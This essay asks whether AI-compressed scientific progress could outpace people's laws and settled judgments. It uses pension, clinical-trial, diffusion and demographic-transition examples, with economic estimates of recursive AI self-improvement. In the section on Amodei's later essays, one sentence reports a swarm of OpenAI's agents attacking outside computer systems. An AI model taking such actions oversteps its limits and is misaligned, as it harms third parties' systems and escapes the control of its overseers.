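# When Change Comes Too Fast to Judge: AI, Compressed Progress and Goals People Already Endorse

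## A century of progress in a decade, and the question it raises

Several people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to bring about, within a few years, scientific and economic change that would otherwise take many decades. This is called compressed progress. Most of the debate over these forecasts is about whether they will come true, or whether people could keep control of the AI systems involved. A narrower question gets less attention. Nearly everyone already wants much of what the forecasters promise, such as fewer children dying of malaria, an end to most cancers, and poor countries growing rich. If these things arrive, the AI systems work as intended, and nobody uses them to start a war or seize a government, could the speed of the change alone still cause trouble?

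The worry is that change could come too fast for people to judge it, because their judgments come from the conditions they know. People know roughly how to live with the illnesses, incomes and lifespans they have, because their laws, habits and moral views developed under those conditions. They can also picture a richer and healthier country, since some such countries exist. But nobody has lived in a society where medicine has advanced by fifty years while pension law has advanced by only five.

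### What the forecasters expect

The best-known version of the forecast is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and began his career as a biologist, expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. By his rough count, more than half of all progress in biology arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Small numbers of gifted people make these discoveries, often long after they first became possible, so more talent should produce more of them, and sooner. He guesses that the rate of discovery could rise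 tenfold or more. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed and some experiments depend on the results of others.

Amodei guesses that the results would include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases, the prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He is less confident about poverty, since economies depend on governments, habits and honest officials as well as on intelligence. Still, he thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, which doubles an economy in under four years and would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present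 income per head in about the same 5 to 10 years. His best precedent, the East Asian economies of the late twentieth century, grew at about 10% a year.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar figure for technology in general, but they count research effort where Amodei counts discoveries. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, so the combined total will climb steeply once AI work matches human work. They allow for diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. By their estimates, a century of progress in ten years would then take a 600-fold rise in research effort, or about one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold. Even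 after discounting for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

These projections extrapolate from trends in computing, and readers may discount them heavily. But the question about speed arises even if progress is much slower than projected. A country that went through thirty years of change in ten would face a milder form of it.

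### 1925 to 2025, ten times faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by imagining the past century at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes late that year. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the Manhattan Project begins in October, and three months later the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the Moon by mid-1929. As the European empires break up, thirty new states write constitutions within a year.

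Most of the argument rests on the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. If events had moved ten times as fast, the thirteen-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

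That is one participant's opinion about something that never happened, and it proves little by itself. But the case is still informative, because neither government wanted a nuclear war and more time didn't change that. If Robert Kennedy was right, the extra days changed only the means they chose, and a different choice might have killed everyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment depends on technology speeding up while thinking, learning and elections keep their old pace. They grant that if everything ran ten times faster, human thought included, nobody living through it could tell. So they offer a second version, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its real dates but every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

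The second version is arguably better, because the first speeds up too much. In 1962, part of the deadline depended on how soon crews could make the missile sites ready, and the rest depended on how fast leaders could draft, translate and argue. Faster technology would have shortened only the engineering part. Finding out how many real decisions have deadlines set by engineering would take evidence that a thought experiment cannot supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that faster progress would bring distinctive problems, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they do not claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

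### Twice as many people over eighty

An example less dramatic than nuclear war, with invented figures, is more useful for defining terms. A country has 60 million people, 3 million of them over 80. Each year half a million people turn 80, and about 300,000 of those already past 80 die. A new treatment then prevents most deaths from cancer, heart disease and dementia in old age, and deaths among the over-80s fall to 50,000 a year. The group now grows by 450,000 a year, so in a little under seven years it doubles to 6 million, or about one person in ten. Medicine could not make this happen much faster, because even if nobody over 80 died, the doubling would take six years at the rate people turn 80.

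The treatment meets an *endorsed goal*, meaning an outcome that most people affected already want on reflection. Not everything in the forecasts does. Most people know they don't want their mother to die of bowel cancer, but they have barely considered whether they want to live to 150. Amodei expects embryo screening for complex traits to be controversial, and he grants that his vision rests on values and political choices that not everyone will share.

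A *settled judgment* is an evaluation that stays stable after experience, argument and time, and that people can apply with confidence. Many countries have something close to a settled judgment that a person who has worked for forty years may retire, and that the young will help pay for it. That view formed when most people died within about twenty years of retiring. It may still hold for someone who draws a pension for forty years, but nobody has had to find out, and wanting a cure that lengthens lives doesn't settle the question. So a country can be sure about a goal but unsure about the questions that come with it, such as who pays, who retires, and when children inherit.

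The *transitional world* is the state of a society while a change is under way. In the example, it is those seven years. The country's age structure at the end of them need not be strange, since about one person in ten in Japan is over 80 today. The transition has its own difficulty. Amodei notes in a footnote that if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, people might not know it within the 5 to 10 years, since only time can show how long the treated will live. A finance minister in year three would have to set pension contributions without knowing whether the new 80-year-olds will live to 90 or 120.

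The same distinction applies to Amodei's hope that medical progress will improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American programmes for pensions and for health care in old age. He expects this because the ratio of working-age to retired people will change drastically. He may be right in the long run, if healthy people work longer and productivity rises sharply. But in the imaginary country, the ratio falls at first under the existing pension rules. There are 3 million more people over 80 and no extra workers until the retirement age changes, which the voters affected may oppose.

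This matters more when something powerful is pushing towards the goal. A health ministry, company or AI system that optimizes needs a target it can measure, and people pick targets that have gone along with what they value under the conditions they know. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* gives the example of social media feeds, whose algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling but serve their long-term wishes badly. Amodei wants markers of ageing that resist the same failure, because a drug might improve a blood test without lengthening anyone's life. Rapid change can also make a target fail when nobody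 games it, because the conditions that made it a good stand-in can disappear. Years lived past 80 may track a good old age tolerably well while people who reach 90 tend to have some savings and a place in a family that planned for them. In the transitional world that link could weaken, and a system built to maximize survival would keep doing so after the reason for choosing that target had gone. To correct it, people would have to notice the failure and agree on what they wanted instead, and that agreement requires a settled judgment.

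### Three claims about speed

Warnings about fast progress tend to combine claims that need different evidence. One is that the resulting world would be unfamiliar. This is clearly true of parts of the forecast, such as 150-year lives or an economy with no need for human work, but false or nearly false of a country with less cancer and more old people. Unfamiliarity also has little to do with pace, since a world of 150-year-olds would be strange even if medicine took three centuries to produce it.

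A separate claim is that, on the way to the endorsed goal, a society would pass through conditions that its laws, norms and settled judgments do not cover. This could be true even if people know both the starting point and the goal well.

Another claim is that the route to the new state would be harmful, causing losses that the new state by itself would not. A change can be unfamiliar without doing this kind of harm. Mobile phones spread through ordinary markets across sub-Saharan Africa, in societies with no experience of them, and few people would call the result a disaster. Familiar changes can also hurt people, as when a town's only factory closes and everyone understands what that means. Even a harmful route may be well worth taking. In the imaginary country, the treatment saves 250,000 lives a year, and confusion over pensions would have to be very bad to outweigh that.

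The real dispute is over the two claims about the route, and the forecasters themselves disagree about them. In another footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that people can handle only so much change at once, and that the pace he forecast was probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". In January 2026 he raised this doubt in the main text of *The Adolescence of Technology*, which lists five dangers. Four are AI systems that act against human wishes, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, and economic disruption. In discussing the fifth, "indirect effects", he supposes that people have dealt with the other four and that the benefits are coming in. Even then, he writes, society will have to deal with problems caused by rapid progress, and those may arrive quickly too.

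This is a significant concession from Amodei, who also made the optimistic case, but he gives it little support. He calls the section a catchall for unknown unknowns and offers three illustrations. Attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. People might become addicted to AI companions, or let an AI direct their whole day, through legal and consensual business. And people might fail to find purpose once their work has lost its economic value. Amodei names the rate of change as the cause, but addiction to an AI companion would be bad at any speed, and so would a drug that made its users clever and ruthless. Faster change would mainly leave less time to catch the mistake. He describes only the loss of purpose as a transition that society might handle badly.

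Amodei's later essays move towards slowing down, for reasons that only partly bear on this argument. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and complains that regulators will hold back progress in fields such as medicine. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asks the industry to improve its models more slowly, mainly because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. It mentions more time for public deliberation as a further benefit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still describes a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but calls for slowing down enough to steer safely, with speed limits set in law. Amodei still hopes that most major diseases can be cured within 5 to 10 years.

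Altman, who runs OpenAI, took a much more relaxed view in June 2025. He argued that people can adapt to almost anything, and that technical wonders soon become routine and then the minimum people expect. Exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so he thought living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected fast-growing wealth to allow policies that no government could consider now. In effect, Altman accepts that the path is unfamiliar but denies that it has to be very painful. Outlook India, in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, reported that he backed Amodei's call in September 2026. That call was chiefly about safety, so he can support it and still think that people adapt well.

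Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, disputes the evidence for this calm. He argues that people are not really used to AI. They are busy with their lives, so they pick up a few easy uses and find ways to ignore the rest. If he is right, there has been little fuss so far because most people have not had to change much for AI. That gives little evidence of how they would cope with something hard to ignore, such as a pension system with twice as many members over 80.

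Altman writes of looking back "in a few decades" on gradual changes that have added up to something big. Earlier generations had about that long to adapt. Yet in the same essay he imagines a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. Both can be true only if discoveries keep reaching hospitals, workplaces and families at roughly the old rate, however fast laboratories make them. In that case people may well adapt as he expects. But if daily life speeds up along with the research, how people adapted in the past is a much weaker guide.

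## How faster research becomes faster social change

Research changes daily life through a series of steps. Researchers discover something, a company or hospital makes it usable, people start using it, and their work, habits and institutions change around it. AI could make the first step much faster and leave the last almost as slow as before, so daily life might not speed up along with research. A laboratory might find a promising drug in a week, but volunteers would still have to take it for months, doctors would have to learn when to prescribe it, and pension officials would have to notice that their members were living longer.

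### More research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before.

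Such growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does little of the research, but the effect suddenly becomes large. Suppose human scientists supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing 25-fold a year. After one year, AI supplies 25 units, and the total has risen from 101 to 129. After two years, AI supplies 625 units, and the total is about 733.

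MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on growth staying that fast. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger by the time AI matches human research effort, and AI effort then grows only fivefold a year. They round their estimate of the increase needed from 600-fold up to 1,000-fold, then multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The conservative scenario still produces a thousand times the resulting 10,000-fold increase.

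The argument depends on the factor of ten, which is a guess. If a field has to wait for a particle accelerator or a ten-year study, even a lot of extra thinking may not help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, simulate some experiments and design the rest far better. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, and argue that fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could add up to a century's worth in ten years, even if medicine stood still.

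That reply makes the forecast easier to defend but weakens its link to the goals people endorse, because a decade could count as a century of progress without a single new cure. The average also hides the gap between the fastest and slowest fields, which matters most here.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Research effort would grow faster still if each generation of AI helped enough in building the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the chance of such a feedback loop was roughly even. In September 2026, economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the idea with the available data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al.). They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI improves at a rising rate even though nobody adds researchers or chips.

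In this loop, better AI adds to research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is more than one, but if the product is less than one, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

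Two of the three have rough estimates. AI companies have roughly tripled their research staff and experimental computing each year, and their algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so the elasticity of efficiency with respect to research effort is about one. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort without new staff or chips, which is roughly 15% more research effort for each point.

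The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right and AI had given them no help at the start, their productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point.

This calculation is uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They have almost no direct evidence of how much a point adds to research effort. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and research needs more than human labour, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably helped more than the earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency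 range from about threefold to tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and by the engineers' estimate the loop would then already be sustaining itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself by September 2026, and a poor guide to 2027.

A feedback loop might also speed up only some kinds of work. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming, games and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow skills than across the economy. They expect it could solve old mathematical puzzles and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields advance slowly. People can also slow AI development. Local opposition led developers to cancel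 at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### From a discovery to a treatment

Amodei asks what a task needs besides intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and similarly a laboratory may have more good ideas than it can test. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system. The first is the fixed speed of biological processes in cells, animals and patients. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and a reasonable unwillingness to be harmed. Finally, the laws of physics limit what any system can do.

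Some of these limits would loosen with time. AI could develop cell tests to replace animal tests, or help governments design better trial rules. So Amodei expects AI to run into obstacles at first and gradually find ways around them.

Amodei's main example is clinical trials. They involve a lot of bureaucracy, but he argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Researchers need a very large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance differences between patients, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients required. A small trial would be enough to show that a drug cured most patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Medicine could be transformed in 5 to 10 years if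 a good drug took about a year from start to finish, and companies tested many drugs at once and needed only a few attempts at each.

This is persuasive for treatments with large, quick effects. COVID vaccine trials were also helped by how widespread the virus was, because enough unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill to show the difference. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds is harder to test. However well it works, researchers have to wait for people in the comparison group to develop the disease, or find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts it. Some side effects may also take ten years to appear. Without early signs of benefit and harm, a government would have to choose between waiting and letting millions of people take a drug whose long-term effects nobody knows.

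### Decades or years to spread

The best-known case for expecting slow change concerns the later steps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, deciding to use those products, and diffusion, the wider process in which firms, laws and habits adjust. They think each stage has its own speed limit, so even an unlimited speed-up in AI methods would not by itself transform the economy. They expect that transformation to take decades.

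Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little measurable effect on factory productivity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did not help much. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Firms had to work this out by trial and error.

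The process is slower where mistakes can kill. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car must drive on real roads to learn, and its makers cannot let it crash thousands of times. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in part it was detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will need to learn some things through experiments on people and organisations, such as trials of new drugs or economic policies, and that societies will not and should not let it run such experiments freely.

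Amodei answers this kind of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He agrees that diffusion is slow in places, and he knows companies that will take years to adopt AI, but he says that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time", and perhaps less than people expect. He argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups will either help slow firms use it or take their customers. The point about start-ups is his best reply to the electricity example. A factory owner in 1900 could keep his steam engine for years if his rivals kept theirs, but a new rival with a modern factory could put him out of business.

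Amodei was writing about jobs, and a few years' delay may be small comfort to someone who expects to lose one. But to judge a change before it is complete, people mainly need time. If a change takes thirty years, voters can watch it happen, compare countries that handled it differently, and change the law more than once. So it matters a great deal whether slow diffusion would give people three years or thirty.

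### Adoption is rising faster than its effects

Recent figures partly support each side. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. In November 2025 it widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older figures are not comparable. On the new question, 17.3% of businesses were using AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a chart of the data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Growth seems to have sped up in the summer, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at no more than 20% until early May.

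At the average pace of those eleven months, half of American businesses would be using AI in about three more years. That is much faster than the spread of electric factories. Adoption also varies by firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the Bureau's 22 October release and found AI in use at 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Other measures give higher totals. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which appears to use payment records instead of a survey.

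None of these figures measures how much firms have changed, because a company that asks a chatbot to improve one email counts as a user. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Small firms show a similar gap. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for American small businesses. It found that 86% used AI but only 15% had made it fully part of their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners chose to join a business course, so they are probably keener than most.

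AI is spreading through firms within years, while its measured effects remain small, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But Amodei's view also allows for small effects this early. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and four years after Edison's power station opened, nobody could have told whether the productivity gains from electricity would take ten years or forty.

Software offers a more direct test, because researchers can follow the work from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes to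 their code 180% more often. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work, which means AI output can hardly replace it. If finishing a product takes code and human effort in equal measure, then at that elasticity even an unlimited supply of code, with no extra human effort, would raise output by only about 26%.

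Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them. Their data also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

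Software should be one of the easiest places for faster work to become faster change, since it needs no laboratory and costs almost nothing to distribute. If a near-tripling of activity there has led to 30% more releases and no more use, a tenfold speed-up in daily life seems far off. That could change if better AI takes over more of the stages that still depend on people. Software is also a poor guide to medicine, because most people already have as many apps as they want, while very few cancer patients would ignore a drug that worked. Amodei observes that medicines generally do reach patients once they exist, however slowly companies develop them. By contrast, regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.

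### What could run ten times faster

A tenfold speed-up is most plausible in work that computers can do and check, such as much of mathematics, some programming and the design of molecules. It is also possible in trials of drugs with large, quick effects, which often take six years or more now and would take about one in Amodei's account. Manufacturing might follow later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build the factories that make more robots, but only after a gradual start, because people will have to build the first ones.

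Other things would barely speed up. Children would still take about eighteen years to grow up, and a twenty-year study would still take twenty years. Firms, schools and hospitals fall between these extremes. They can reorganise faster than they did during electrification, but they still depend on people learning new work and trusting new tools. There is no evidence in the 2026 figures that they are close to reorganising ten times faster.

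If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every part of society, most of the worry about speed goes away. However fast laboratories made discoveries, the results would still reach people over decades. People would have time to adjust their laws and habits, but they would also wait decades for many of the benefits.

But diffusion could be slow in some places and fast in others. That would produce *unequal acceleration*, in which some processes speed up while others that depend on them, or have to respond to them, keep their old pace. Amodei imagines one version, in which Silicon Valley's economy runs at a different speed from the rest of the world's.

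Another version could come from the goals people want most. A drug that prevented most deaths from cancer and dementia could reach most old people within a few years of approval, because patients would demand it, doctors already know how to prescribe drugs, and in rich countries insurers or governments already pay for them. Raising the retirement age would have no comparable route, because few people want it and a legislature has to agree to it. In the imaginary country, the number of people over 80 could double before the legislature agreed.

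## How the route between two familiar worlds can be unfamiliar

If the imaginary country could change its pension law as fast as its medicine, having twice as many people over 80 would cause much less trouble. The population would age sooner, but the money to support the old would also come sooner. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, history would run much as before if everything sped up equally, so the trouble comes from unequal acceleration.

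### An hour and forty minutes a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe unequal acceleration in two ways, as a century squeezed into a decade and as a century in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Both leave people about a tenth of the usual time to think about each invention, but they differ in how much calendar time passes. In the sleepy century, a baby born in 1925 still grows up by 1943, and Americans still hold 25 presidential elections, although they come to each one badly prepared. In the compressed decade, the baby is only ten at the end, and Americans hold two or three elections. The sleepy version therefore illustrates the shortage of time to think, but not the effect on processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as growing up, serving a term of office, or waiting to see whether a drug does harm after ten years. Good advice can help people use their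 limited thinking time better, but it can't speed up those processes.

### A model with two clocks

A small model shows how much unequal acceleration could matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Technology moves steadily from 0 to 1 over T years. An institution, such as pension law, also starts at 0 and moves towards wherever technology has got to. The further behind it is, the faster it moves. Its speed depends on a time constant, τ (the Greek letter tau). If technology stopped, the institution would close about 63% of the remaining gap in τ years. When technology reaches 1, the gap between the two is

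(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

With τ at 15 years, the results are as follows.

| Years technology takes to go from 0 to 1 | Gap when it gets there | Further years until the gap falls to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 24 |

Given enough time, the institution ends up about fifteen years behind the technology. If the technological transition takes a century, that lag amounts to 15% of the total change, but if it takes a decade, the lag is longer than the whole transition, and most of the change happens before the institution has properly begun to adapt. If the institution also adapted ten times faster, with τ at a year and a half, the gap would be 15% again, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about equal acceleration implies.

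All three runs start and end in the same place, but people live through different conditions on the way. In the hundred-year run, the institution is never more than 0.15 behind technology. In the ten-year run, technology reaches 1 while the institution is still at 0.27, so people live with new technology under much older rules than anyone in the hundred-year run would see alongside it.

The total gap over all years, including those after technology stops, is the same in all three runs, so the model doesn't show that the faster run is worse. The fast run has a large gap for a few decades, while the slow run has a small one for a century. The fast run also delivers all the new technology ninety years earlier. It does more harm overall only if doubling the gap more than doubles the harm, and the model includes no assumption about that.

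Real institutions also move less smoothly than this. A legislature may do nothing for twenty years and then pass a whole reform in one session. A large gap may make it act sooner, because voters start to complain, or keep it from acting, because the reform has become so expensive. The table would overstate the problem in the first case, since τ would shrink as the gap grew, and understate it in the second.

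### Why Mexico's population grew sevenfold

The demographic transition, in which a society goes from many births and deaths to few of either, is a real case of two familiar worlds with a very different period between them. Livi-Bacci (2017) writes in *Toward Order and Efficiency* that women in the old societies of Europe had to bear about six children just to replace the population, because between a third and a half of all children died before they could have children of their own. In the new societies, about two births per woman are enough. Population changes slowly in both kinds of society. During the transition, though, deaths usually fall before births do, so the population grows fast until births fall too.

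Demographers measure total growth over the transition with a multiplier, the population at the end divided by the population at the start. Livi-Bacci gives the multipliers that the French demographer Jean-Claude Chesnais calculated for eight countries.

| Country | Transition | Length in years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1785–1970 | 185 | 1.62 |
| Soviet Union | 1896–1965 | 69 | 2.05 |
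| Germany | 1876–1965 | 89 | 2.11 |
| Italy | 1876–1965 | 89 | 2.26 |
| China | 1930–2000 | 70 | 2.46 |
| Sweden | 1810–1960 | 150 | 3.83 |
| Taiwan | 1920–1990 | 70 | 4.35 |
| Mexico | 1920–2000 | 80 | 7.02 |

Chesnais published these figures in 1986, so the later dates for China, Taiwan and Mexico were projections. The projection for Mexico held up well, as the country's census counted about 14 million people in 1921 and 97 million in 2000.

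The length of the transition explains very little of the difference in growth. The Soviet Union and Taiwan took almost exactly the same time, but Taiwan's multiplier was more than twice as large. Sweden took nearly as long as France but grew far more.

The delay between the two declines explains much more of the growth. Suppose the yearly birth and death rates both fall by 25 per thousand people, and births follow the same path as deaths but some years later. A ten-year delay then makes the final population about 1.3 times as large as it would be with no delay, and a fifty-year delay makes it about 3.5 times as large. These figures are the same whether each decline takes thirty years or a hundred. If the whole transition ran ten times faster, the fifty-year delay would shrink to five, and the final population would be only about 13% larger than with no delay. A faster transition would therefore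 by itself mean less growth, because women would still have babies at the usual pace but would have fewer years in which to have the extra ones.

The comparison between France and Mexico in Chesnais's *L'effet multiplicatif de la transition démographique* (1979) fits this arithmetic. French births started to fall before deaths did. In other European countries, births began to fall between a few years and a quarter of a century after deaths, but in Mexico the delay was more than fifty years. Mexico's death rate also fell four times as fast as France's, which made the gap wide early on. How fast births eventually fell also mattered. Chesnais projected a multiplier of 7 if Mexican growth returned to its old rate within 25 years, and 10 if that took 45.

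He also worked through an invented country whose transition lasts 85 years. The multiplier is 5.5 if population growth peaks at 3% a year, and 9.3 if it peaks at 4% with the same dates. To reach a multiplier of 9.3 with a 3% peak, the transition would have to last another 25 to 35 years. A wide gap between births and deaths therefore matters more than a long transition. Rapid change does harm when deaths fall suddenly and births do not respond, because this opens a wide gap.

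Later demographic transitions have generally been both faster and larger, so it is easy to blame their speed for problems that may come from their size. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) estimates when births and deaths began and stopped falling in countries around the world. Completed declines in deaths took about 150 years on average if they began before 1870, and a little over 40 if they began between 1960 and 1990. For births, the average fell from more than 150 years to about 35. Counting only completed declines biases the recent averages toward fast ones, but the yearly rate of decline, which can also be estimated for unfinished transitions, shows the same acceleration.

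Deaths began to fall at lower and lower incomes, from an average of about $1,900 a head for transitions before 1870 to $984 for those between 1960 and 1990, in 2011 dollars. Births showed no such trend until after 1990. In the groups that started between 1930 and 1990, births began to fall at about $2,850 a head. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner think deaths could fall in countries that were still poor because vaccines, sanitation and medical knowledge spread from places where research had moved quickly. Decisions about family size seem to have depended for longer on development at home, including local schools, jobs and customs. Compressed progress might cause the same kind of unequal acceleration.

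Speed may also have lengthened the delay directly. Swedish life expectancy took about 90 years to rise from 45 to 70, and Indonesia's took about 40. Skirbekk, Stonawski and Alfani (2014), in *Consequences of a universal European demographic transition*, suggest that slow improvement helped European couples predict how many of their children would survive. A woman who grew up when half of all children died has little reason to stop at two births, even if a vaccine has since made two enough. This explanation is plausible, but Europeans also married later and already had smaller families, typically four or five children compared with six to eight elsewhere, so their birth rates had less far to fall.

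Rapid population growth strained Mexico. At its peak in the 1950s to 1970s, natural growth was 3.4% a year, which doubles a population in about twenty years. The country needed twice as many schools, homes and jobs in that time to provide for people as well as before. The larger population was not a loss in itself, because many of the extra people were children who would otherwise have died. Slowing the fall in deaths to match the fall in births would have been monstrous.

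The route also affected the outcome. "Low mortality and low fertility" describes both France and Mexico at the end of their transitions, but doesn't specify their population sizes. The same three researchers simulated other routes in *Global and Regional Population Growth* (2014) and found that if Africa had followed the French pattern since 1820, it would have had about 150 million people in 2010 instead of just over a billion. People who agree on a goal may be agreeing on only a few of the things that will be true when they reach it.

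### What lags behind what?

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the general idea *cultural lag*. He divided culture into material things, such as factories and machines, and adaptive culture, the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to live with them. He thought material things usually changed first, while the adaptive culture suited to the old conditions continued for a while under the new ones.

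His most detailed case was compensation for accidents at work. American factories had become so dangerous that by 1917 an estimated 28,000 people a year were dying in them. Under the older laws, an injured worker usually had to sue his employer or settle with him. An Illinois commission found that only 53% of those who received compensation had got it within two years. Germany had introduced a scheme in 1884 that paid injured workers almost automatically, so the idea was already known, but most American states didn't adopt one until the 1910s.

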